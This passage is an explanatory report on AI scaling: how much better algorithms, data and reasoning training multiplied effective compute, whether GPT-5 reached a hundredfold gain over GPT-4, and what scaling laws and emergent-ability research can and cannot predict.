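Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing factor is a matter of size. They trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the reducible loss of each. In both cases, the loss falls as a power of compute C:

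transformer: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

Because the exponents differ, the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute raises it by a factor of about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 times at a fairly high prediction error and 29 times at a lower one. At the compute typical of 2017, it would be about 77 times.

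The other gain that grows with scale is the better balance between model size and data introduced in 2022. Developers following the 2020 advice made their models too large for the amount of text they used, and the waste increased with the size of the run. The other changes to transformers since 2017 give roughly the same saving at any size, because transformers with and without them improved at almost the same rate as they were scaled up.

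Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models' training compute in 2023, gives efficiency gains of 352 times from the switch to transformers, 3.7 times from a better balance between model size and training data, and 2.6 times from everything else. Together, these multiply to about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The first two sources account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

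The yearly rate therefore depends on the baseline. If a developer keeps using the same transformer and only adds compute at the usual rate, the model's efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Every GPT model is a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the largest gain in this reconstruction, can't explain any difference between GPT-4 and a later GPT model. The gain from rebalancing may not count either, because the corrected advice came out in March 2022, early enough for OpenAI to have used it for GPT-4. A rate averaged over 2012 to 2023 is therefore a questionable guide to progress after GPT-4.

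The weak point is the extrapolation. The LSTM runs stopped short of 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 results depend on the curves staying straight over another five orders of magnitude, and GPT-4's compute is three orders of magnitude beyond that. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had put as much effort into tuning them as they have into tuning transformers.

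Epoch AI's newsletter published a reply to an earlier version of the paper, which estimated a total gain of over 20,000 times at 10²³ FLOP. The reply's author accepts that dependence on scale probably explains part of the rapid progress in his own estimates. But he objects to the long extrapolation and the lack of experiments on data and post-training. He also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so gains that depend on growing compute can't explain that improvement.

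That last objection is strong for the period after GPT-4. The models in Scher's data date from 2023 to 2025, after the switch to transformers, yet the compute needed for a given score fell quickly.

### Better data

Better training data is the most likely explanation for the rest. Beren argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the gains that compute doesn't explain, because much of the improvement comes from better data. According to Epoch AI's summary, his evidence is that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a training data supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

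Patel and Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by measuring the gains from newer models and newer data separately. Their models ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model that includes most of the refinements described above. The oldest dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest was UltraFineWeb, drawn from the whole web using a separate program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Newer data made more difference than newer models, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that most of the progress in those years was just better data engineering.

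Direct measurements of data quality show smaller gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which most of the older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. The creators of the best new dataset claimed a tenfold gain. A factor of three to ten is large for a single improvement, but it is far less than a tenfold gain every year for several years.

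Targeted training data may partly explain why estimates from benchmark scores are higher than those from text prediction, since text chosen to raise a benchmark score may do little to improve the prediction of ordinary web pages. If so, the higher estimates partly reflect what developers chose to target, and they overstate progress on tasks that nobody tests.

### The rates side by side

Two 2026 reviews of this evidence reached different figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree less than they seem to: the eight-month halving time from the 2024 paper, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about 4 times a year, and 3 times a year from a study of prices. The price study found that the cost of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, then removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Its estimate measures the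 efficiency of *running* a model, which can improve without any gain in training efficiency.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that better algorithms and data multiply effective compute by 10 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This covers all training, including post-training. Its author says his guess could easily change. He considers "several times per year" safer, partly because estimates from different methods are all consistent with it. He also cites gpt-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, which took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. Another statistical estimate in his survey, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), is 3 times a year.

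The best-supported estimate is still that better algorithms and data multiply the effective compute of pre-training by about 3 each year, though the true rate since GPT-4 could be lower if the big gains came earlier. A factor of 6 to 10 a year is reasonable for everything that raises the benchmark scores of leading models. That higher range already includes some of the gains from reasoning training, so multiplying by a separate factor for reasoning would count those gains twice.

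| Estimate | What it includes | Rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training only, relative to an LSTM, 2012–2023; leaves out better data | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 (from changing the exponent gap by a quarter) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training only, including better data, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%); 1.5 to 64 with updated data |
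| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training, some post-training | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | Everything that raises benchmark scores, except distillation where known | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most efficient models | The same | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 2 to 50 (80%) |
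| MIRI, catch-up only | Everything that raises benchmark scores, including distillation | 16 to 60 times; overall view 20 | 2 to 200 (80%, for the overall view) |

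## Did GPT-5 reach a hundredfold once everything is counted?

GPT-5 probably reached a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute on mathematics and programming tests, but its pre-training alone probably fell short of that. If its raw compute was about twice GPT-4's, better methods had to supply the remaining factor of 50. Much of that could only have come from reasoning training, which added little to the FLOP count but greatly raised some scores.

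### Putting post-training in units of compute

Researchers compare such gains with extra FLOP by calculating a compute-equivalent gain. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, at the best balance of size and data, and record its score p.
2. Train a model with the same C, add the new technique, and record its score p*.
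3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to score p*.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the tools on those tests was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute.

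They ran no experiments and worked from results in other papers, so many of their figures are lower bounds. The Toolformer results show that it beat GPT-3, for example, but not how much larger a model without tools would have had to be to draw level. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and many were worth more than 20. Adding a technique usually took less than 1% of the original training compute, though some made the model far more expensive to run:

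| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and letting a second model pick one | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
| Further training on cleaned scientific text, plus a majority vote among answers | over 6 on two science benchmarks, over 2,000 on two in mathematics | over 16 times for science, over 64 for mathematics |
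| InstructGPT | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | unchanged |

The last row is a good reason not to treat these numbers as general multipliers. InstructGPT was surely not as good overall as a GPT-3 trained with 3,900 times the compute would have been. More pre-training tends to help with nearly everything, while a post-training technique often helps in only one area.

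The answer also depends on how gains are measured. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* calculates compute-equivalent gains from prediction error, using a scaled-down GPT-2. Reasoning training would presumably count for very little on that measure, since its purpose isn't to predict web pages better. The same article quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that most of the multipliers leading companies find are around 1.2, some are around 2, and an occasional one is around 10.

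### What reasoning training is worth

Reasoning training looks like one of the rare large algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares pairs of models, such as GPT-4o and o1, in which the second is probably the first with reasoning training added. The second model most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the first. Epoch fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to benchmark score for OpenAI's GPT series, then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute.

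On GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, the gain was a factor of about 9. Epoch repeated the analysis on two sets of competition mathematics problems, with other OpenAI models, and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from a factor of 1 to a factor of 100, with a central estimate of about 10. That matches the tenfold saving in pre-training that Epoch later used to explain why OpenAI could make GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

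The gain varies a lot by benchmark. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest reasoning budget, the gain was four times as high on a mock mathematics competition as on GPQA. The pairings are also guesses, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have improvements over Claude 3.5 Sonnet besides reasoning.

Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. Epoch's curve attributes all of the later GPT models' improvement to compute, although they also had better methods. The curve is therefore too steep and reaches o1's score at too little compute.

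Some of the gain also comes from inference compute. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplies that by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI compared the two settings and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain would then be about 3.2-fold from training multiplied by about 3.2-fold from longer thinking. This overstates training's share, because the model already writes more than its predecessor without extended thinking.

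### How reinforcement learning trades against inference

OpenAI trained o1 with very little reinforcement learning by later standards, so any estimate for GPT-5 has to account for how much more it received. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, studied charts that OpenAI had published. He concluded in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves scores about as much as letting the model use three times as many tokens.

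The main evidence is a pair of graphs from the launch of o1, which plot scores on the AIME mathematics competition against compute on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would therefore take 10,000 times the compute.

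Ord checked this against three other charts:

- During the training of o1 and then o3, reinforcement learning grew by four orders of magnitude, and the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%.
- o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.
- GPT-5 reached o3's scores on GPQA and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, again with about a third of the tokens.

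The GPT-5 comparison is weaker than the others because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning the model had. Ord observes that the saving in tokens fits another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but he inferred that increase from the rule, so he can't use it to test the rule. Developers can also cut token use in other ways, as Anthropic did when it made Claude Sonnet 4 much less wordy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

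To compare inference and reinforcement learning with pre-training, Ord uses an estimate from two earlier studies, one of them about board games, that a hundredfold increase in training compute gives the same improvement as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. If pre-training compute grows by a factor of P, the same improvement would then take P^1.5 times as much inference compute or P³ times as much reinforcement learning compute. A hundredfold increase in pre-training would therefore be equivalent to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

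If GPT-5 had a hundred times as much reinforcement learning as o1, the extra training was worth a 100^(1/3)-fold, or about 4.6-fold, increase in pre-training compute, on top of the roughly tenfold gain o1 already had over GPT-4o.

These gains took little extra compute only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the run. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in it multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggests Grok 4 had reached this point. Ord thought OpenAI hadn't quite reached it by November 2025 but was probably close.

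Critics have disputed both the exponent and the use of one exchange rate for every task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence thin because it consists of slopes read from a few points on charts that mostly lack absolute figures. Better training methods can also change the slope. An improved recipe more than doubled it in one study, though that study used much less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch thinks OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it was such a small part of the total.

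Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each FLOP of reinforcement learning. In the comments on *How well does RL scale?*, the forum version of his essay, one reader replied that a constant disadvantage would only shift the curve sideways, and that the disadvantage would have to grow during training to make the curve flatter. Ord agreed, and the two worked out a mechanism that would make it grow. The answers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lengthened steadily during training, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would make the exponent about 2 if reinforcement learning were otherwise as efficient as pre-training.

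The reader guessed that the true exponent is between 1.5 and 2. With those values, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by 10 to 22, compared with 4.6 on Ord's figures. So if the critics are right, GPT-5 gained more effective compute from reinforcement learning than Ord's analysis implies.

Another commenter objected that no exchange rate can apply to every task, because inference compute eventually stops helping. GPT-4 would still be much worse than GPT-5 if both used an enormous number of tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* supports part of this, with data in which performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning lets models make use of much longer reasoning, and said most of its benefit came from this. But the longer reasoning adds to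 the cost of every answer.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why newer models use more tokens. One is that they attempt longer tasks, which take more tokens just as they take a person more hours. The other is inference scaling, a term Redwood reserves for gains that require spending more relative to what a human would cost for the same task. On that definition, some of GPT-5's extra inference compute comes from attempting longer tasks and shouldn't count against it.

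### Mathematics, code and everything else

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, science questions and programming. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt. A computer can do this by checking a numerical answer or running a program against tests, but it can't easily score how engaging a short story is.

The benchmark results mostly fit this explanation. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had hardly improved on a test of creative fiction, or on GeoBench, in which models guess the location shown in a photograph. OpenAI reportedly saw little improvement from o1-preview in personal writing and editing. An advance that multiplies effective compute by 10 in mathematics would not increase it on such tasks.

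One exception is AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. Several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on it, even though GPT-4.5 had a reputation for good writing and probably took more compute. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch had suitable pairs of models, only about 10% showed essentially no gain, and most showed a gain of more than five percentage points.

The sample isn't neutral, so this is weaker evidence of a general improvement than it sounds. Benchmark designers prefer short questions with answers they can check, and those are the questions that suit reasoning training. Epoch thought it plausible that the gains extend to a wide range of real work, with much larger returns in mathematics and programming. When it wrote this in 2025, developers were already working on methods for tasks that are harder to check. Later progress on those tasks doesn't raise the figures here,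 because they concern GPT-5.

### Adding up the total

The calculation itself is short:

ratio of effective compute = r × g^2.4

Here r is GPT-5's raw compute divided by GPT-4's, g is the yearly gain from better methods, and 2.4 is the number of years between the two releases. If r is 2, for example, and g is 3, better methods contribute a factor of 3^2.4, or about 14, and effective compute grows about 28 times. With the same r, it grows about 150 times if g is 6 and about 1,550 times if g is 16.

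The table repeats this for other raw ratios. The last column gives the value of g at which the total would be exactly 100.

| Raw ratio, and where it comes from | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 10 times a year | 16 times a year | Yearly gain needed for 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 22 | 120 | 400 | 1,250 | 5.6 |
| 2 (illustration) | 28 | 150 | 500 | 1,550 | 5.1 |
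| 3 (upper end for most leading models of the period) | 42 | 220 | 750 | 2,300 | 4.3 |
| 13 (hardware midpoint for GPT-4.5) | 180 | 960 | 3,300 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 20 (rough maximum for GPT-5) | 280 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 15,500 | 2.0 |

The rate of 3 times a year covers only pre-training, while the rates of 6 and 10 also include post-training. The rate of 16 is MIRI's median for catch-up, so that column is far too high as an estimate for a new leading model. MIRI's headline rate of 60 times a year would give a total of about 37,000.

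If raw compute grew by a factor of 1.6 to 3, the most likely range, then whether GPT-5 reached a hundredfold depends on whether methods improved by more than about 5 times a year. Pre-training methods alone probably didn't, but everything that raises benchmark scores, taken together, probably did, so on that broader measure a hundredfold increase is more likely than not. This is very uncertain, though. Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, which gives a total increase of anywhere from 11 to 24,000 times if raw compute doubled.

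If OpenAI trained GPT-5 on an extraordinary amount of text, its raw ratio could be near the bottom of the table, and even slow progress in methods would have been enough for a hundredfold increase. The time between the two models matters less. Using 2.7 years instead of 2.4, in case the delay between training and release was longer for GPT-4 than for GPT-5, raises the lowest figure for r = 2 from 28 to 39.

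### Counting the same gain twice

The total of 150 already includes gains from reasoning training, because the rate of 6 times a year behind it comes from benchmark scores. Multiplying it by reasoning training's factor of 10, to get 1,500, would count those gains twice.

A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* made a related objection to the MIRI estimate, that its later models were more likely to have been trained to reason. The reply was that a new training method is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. That is fair, but according to the same reply, the comparison may be improper if some models use much more inference compute than others.

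Multiplying by a separate factor for reasoning is legitimate when the base rate leaves it out. The rate of 3 times a year mostly reflects how well models predict text before any reasoning training. Starting from that:

2 (raw compute) × 14 (pre-training methods) × 10 (reasoning) = 280

This estimate falls between the totals of 150 and 500 from benchmark-based rates. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although the two approaches share some of Epoch's data and assumptions. The estimate may still include some overlap, because developers now add worked solutions and other reasoning text to the pre-training data.

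The total depends more on what we include. If we count only the half of the reasoning gain (on a log scale) that Epoch attributes to training, the factor of 10 becomes 3.2 and the total falls from 280 to about 90. If Ord is right that most of the improvement came from longer reasoning, the total falls further. Including his factor of 4.6 for GPT-5's extra reinforcement learning instead raises the total from 280 to about 1,300.

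Whether to count the longer reasoning depends on what the total is used for. Effective compute describes training, and a user who lets a model think for 20 times as long pays for that separately. But GPT-4 couldn't have made good use of all those tokens, and GPT-5 can because of its training. Including the longer reasoning is therefore reasonable when estimating what GPT-5 can do. The lower total, which leaves it out, is a better guide to the cost of each answer or to how good the model is when it replies immediately.

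Benchmark-based rates could also be too *low* for GPT-5. Epoch AI says no existing estimate fully captures progress in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they use for it.

### The same question from GPT-4's side

The definition of effective compute suggests another check. How much compute would OpenAI have needed to match GPT-5 using only the methods behind GPT-4?

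The scores that OpenAI published for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3-mini give a rough idea. GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training and used about 12 times GPT-4o's compute. Suppose that scores follow an S-shaped curve, so that each doubling of compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by a fixed amount. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 then set the slope for each benchmark, and extending the line gives the compute at which a model without reasoning would match o3-mini:

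| Benchmark | Compute needed to match o3-mini, relative to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | about 16,000 times |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | about 420 times |
| GPQA (advanced science) | about 50 times |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | slightly less than GPT-4o's |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | about 0.04 times |

Each line rests on two points, and the SWE-bench figure comes from extending its line to about a thousand times GPT-4.5's compute. GPT-4.5 also used newer methods than GPT-4o, which makes the lines too steep and the multiples too small. Still, o3-mini, a small reasoning model, performed like a model with hundreds or thousands of times GPT-4o's compute on some tests and like one with less compute than GPT-4o on others. GPT-5 is stronger than o3-mini, so matching it in mathematics or programming would take more compute,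 but no single multiple describes all five tests.

The larger multiples also refer to training runs that nobody could carry out. The earlier estimates were 8.4 trillion tokens for a run of GPT-4's size and 75 trillion usable tokens on the web. A developer using each token once would therefore run out of text at (75/8.4)², or about 80 times GPT-4's compute. Repeated text or synthetic data would raise the limit, but large-scale use of synthetic data is one of the newer methods that this comparison has to exclude. Epoch AI likewise says in a note to its reasoning study that the implied pre-training run may be "a purely fictional hypothetical".

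For some tasks, the compute-equivalent gain may be undefined. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 25 times GPT-4's. Long tasks require a model to use tools, notice its mistakes and carry on for many steps. Epoch thinks reinforcement learning let models do tasks, including many of METR's, that they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute. A larger GPT-4 might have learned some of these skills from text alone. But if its score would have levelled off below GPT-5's, then step 3 of the definition has no solution, and the gain should be recorded as undefined rather than as a very large number.

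"GPT-4's methods" is also ambiguous, because step-by-step prompting, better tools and programs that check a model's answers all work on GPT-4 without retraining it, and several of them improved after its release. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 as people could use it in 2025 therefore gives a smaller multiple than using GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in 2023 as the baseline.

### Published totals

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of GPT-5's effective compute relative to GPT-4's. The closest thing from OpenAI came six months before GPT-5's release, when Sam Altman compared reasoning models' benchmark scores with those of a hypothetical GPT-6. Under the numbering convention, GPT-6 would have 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. That figure isn't absurd compared with the 16,000 for SWE-bench, but it can't represent the model as a whole.

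Redwood Research instead gives a general rate, with hardware and methods together increasing effective compute about 15-fold a year, or about 660-fold over 2.4 years. But GPT-5's raw compute grew much more slowly than the trend. If the 15-fold rate includes fourfold yearly growth in raw compute, methods account for a factor of 3.75 a year, which would compound to 24 over 2.4 years. With twice GPT-4's raw compute, the total increase is only about 48-fold.

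## What can be predicted about a model with a hundred times the effective compute?

If a model has a hundred times the effective compute of an earlier one, researchers can make a fairly good forecast of its average error at predicting text. They can also forecast some of its test scores if they have trained smaller models with the same methods, but they cannot reliably forecast which new tasks it will be able to do.

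### From compute to prediction error

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the scaling law that most later work starts from. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. Loss is the usual measure of prediction error. For each token, it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over a large amount of text. The formula has the same form as the one Ho and colleagues used to measure algorithmic progress:

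L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pre-training, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. (This A has nothing to do with the efficiency multiplier A used earlier.)

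The last two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more scale can remove. To see how it depends on compute, suppose a developer has C FLOP and splits them between model size and text as well as possible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the full derivation, which goes roughly like this:

1. Since C = 6ND, the developer can replace D with C/(6N), which leaves N as the only choice.
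2. At the best N, a slightly larger model would help exactly as much as the loss of training text would hurt. Setting the derivative to zero gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
3. Solving for N and D shows that N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D grows as C^(α/(α+β)).
4. With these values, A/N^α and B/D^β both shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Hoffmann and colleagues published α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which makes the exponent −0.154. A hundredfold increase in compute then leaves 100^(−0.154), or about 49%, of the reducible loss.

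The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study by Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. One sign of the error was that the original constants recommend about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20 for Chinchilla, the model they built to test their theory. The constants were wrong because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer, as one of their paper's lead authors later confirmed.

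The refit gives α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, so the compute exponent is −0.178 and a hundredfold increase in effective compute leaves about 44% of the reducible loss. α and β each have a standard error of about 0.02. If those errors are independent, the plausible range is roughly 41% to 47%.

The table applies both fits to a model with GPT-4's estimated compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and to one with a hundred times as much. It uses the unrounded values of the original constants.

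| | Original fit | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
| E, the loss that scale can't remove | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Reducible loss at GPT-4's compute | 0.129 | 0.083 |
| Reducible loss at 100 times GPT-4's compute | 0.063 | 0.036 |
| Change in total loss | 1.822 to 1.757 | 1.900 to 1.854 |

Halving the reducible loss lowers the total loss by only 2% to 4%. On the refit, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 15.0% to 15.7%.

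Changes this small can still matter. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. The refit gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 2.000 for Gopher, a difference of just over 1%. Yet Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. A hundredfold increase from GPT-4's compute would cut the loss by nearly twice the difference between Gopher's loss and Chinchilla's.

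The share of reducible loss that remains is more certain than the amount. The two fits disagree about E by 0.12, which is more than the total reducible loss that the refit leaves at GPT-4's scale. Both fits must also be extrapolated far beyond their data. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs at fixed compute budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly six orders of magnitude below a hundred times GPT-4's compute, and they had already noticed a slight curve in the trend. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that its loss predictions became less accurate as the gap in compute widened.

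These predictions apply to effective as well as raw compute only if the efficiency multiplier is also measured by prediction error. Reasoning training probably does little to reduce that error, so even if GPT-5 reached a hundredfold increase in effective compute as measured by mathematics tests, its loss on ordinary text may not have fallen by as much as the formula gives. It would also be circular to work out a model's effective compute from its test scores and then use the result to predict the same scores.

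### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company made it shortly after training began, using models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The curve it fitted, L(C) = aC^b + c, predicted the final loss almost exactly.

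OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's coding ability on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a model passes by writing a program that works. It extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions were nearly as accurate for four of the other five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

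This successful forecast across a thousandfold gap is good evidence that a developer can predict some things about a model with a hundred times GPT-4's effective compute. But OpenAI needed problems that every one of its small models could solve at least once in many attempts, since otherwise it had no pass rate to extrapolate. That excludes tasks that current models always fail, which are the ones people most want to know about. The forecast was also for the average logarithm of the pass rate across a group of problems, and OpenAI noted that results on a single problem can get worse with scale.

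For at least one task, extrapolation would have predicted the wrong direction of change. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI's earlier models had scored lower as they grew, but GPT-4 scored close to the maximum.

Outsiders are in a weaker position to predict GPT-5's performance than OpenAI was to predict GPT-4's. They have no smaller models built with GPT-5's methods to extrapolate from, and they don't know how those methods differ from GPT-4's.

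### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The score stays near the level of random guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute, then climbs steeply. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³. The paper's appendix lists 137 emergent abilities, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate.

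This can mislead experts, as it did with Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM shared the design features they had suspected, but increasing its training compute from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP was enough to lift its score well above chance. The experts were wrong about what a tenfold increase would do, and a hundredfold increase leaves more room for that kind of mistake.

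Nearly all the abilities for which Wei and colleagues listed a specific threshold appeared between 1.3 × 10²² and 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a range of about 40-fold. A single hundredfold increase starting just below that range would have crossed almost all of those thresholds. But the clustering may be due as much to which model sizes companies had trained as to the abilities themselves.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent and the scorer accepts only a perfect answer, the model passes with probability p⁵:

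| Accuracy per digit | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

A model's accuracy on each digit of an arithmetic problem may improve steadily with scale while its score on whole answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the number of wrong digits instead, the jump disappeared. It also shrank when they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, because the small models got a few problems right that a short test had missed. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

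Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the correct answers was already improving while their scores were still flat. But they argued that this doesn't explain why scores start to rise at a particular scale, or let anyone predict that scale.

Later evidence suggests that some of the jumps are real. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of compute. Models with the same loss scored the same on a range of tasks, whatever their size, as long as the training data and design stayed fixed. On some tasks, performance rose sharply only once the loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes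 that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

Chance also affects what a model learns, because every training run starts from random parameter values. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which models of the same size, differing only in these starting values, either solved a task reliably or failed it completely. Larger models were more likely to succeed. In its own experiments, with ten runs at each of five model sizes, the paper traced jumps in performance to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for the task.

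If that holds for large models, the average over many runs could be smooth and predictable even if the result of any single run is hard to predict, and a developer can afford only one run at the largest scale. But it may not hold, because the experiments stopped at 410 million parameters.

The dispute matters a little less for forecasting than it seems. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, users still experience sudden jumps, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, but someone who tracks the accuracy per digit can anticipate them. It is hard, though, to know which underlying quantity to track for a task that no model can do yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the question as open and says researchers disagree on how unpredictable these leaps are.

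### Do ordinary test scores follow from compute?

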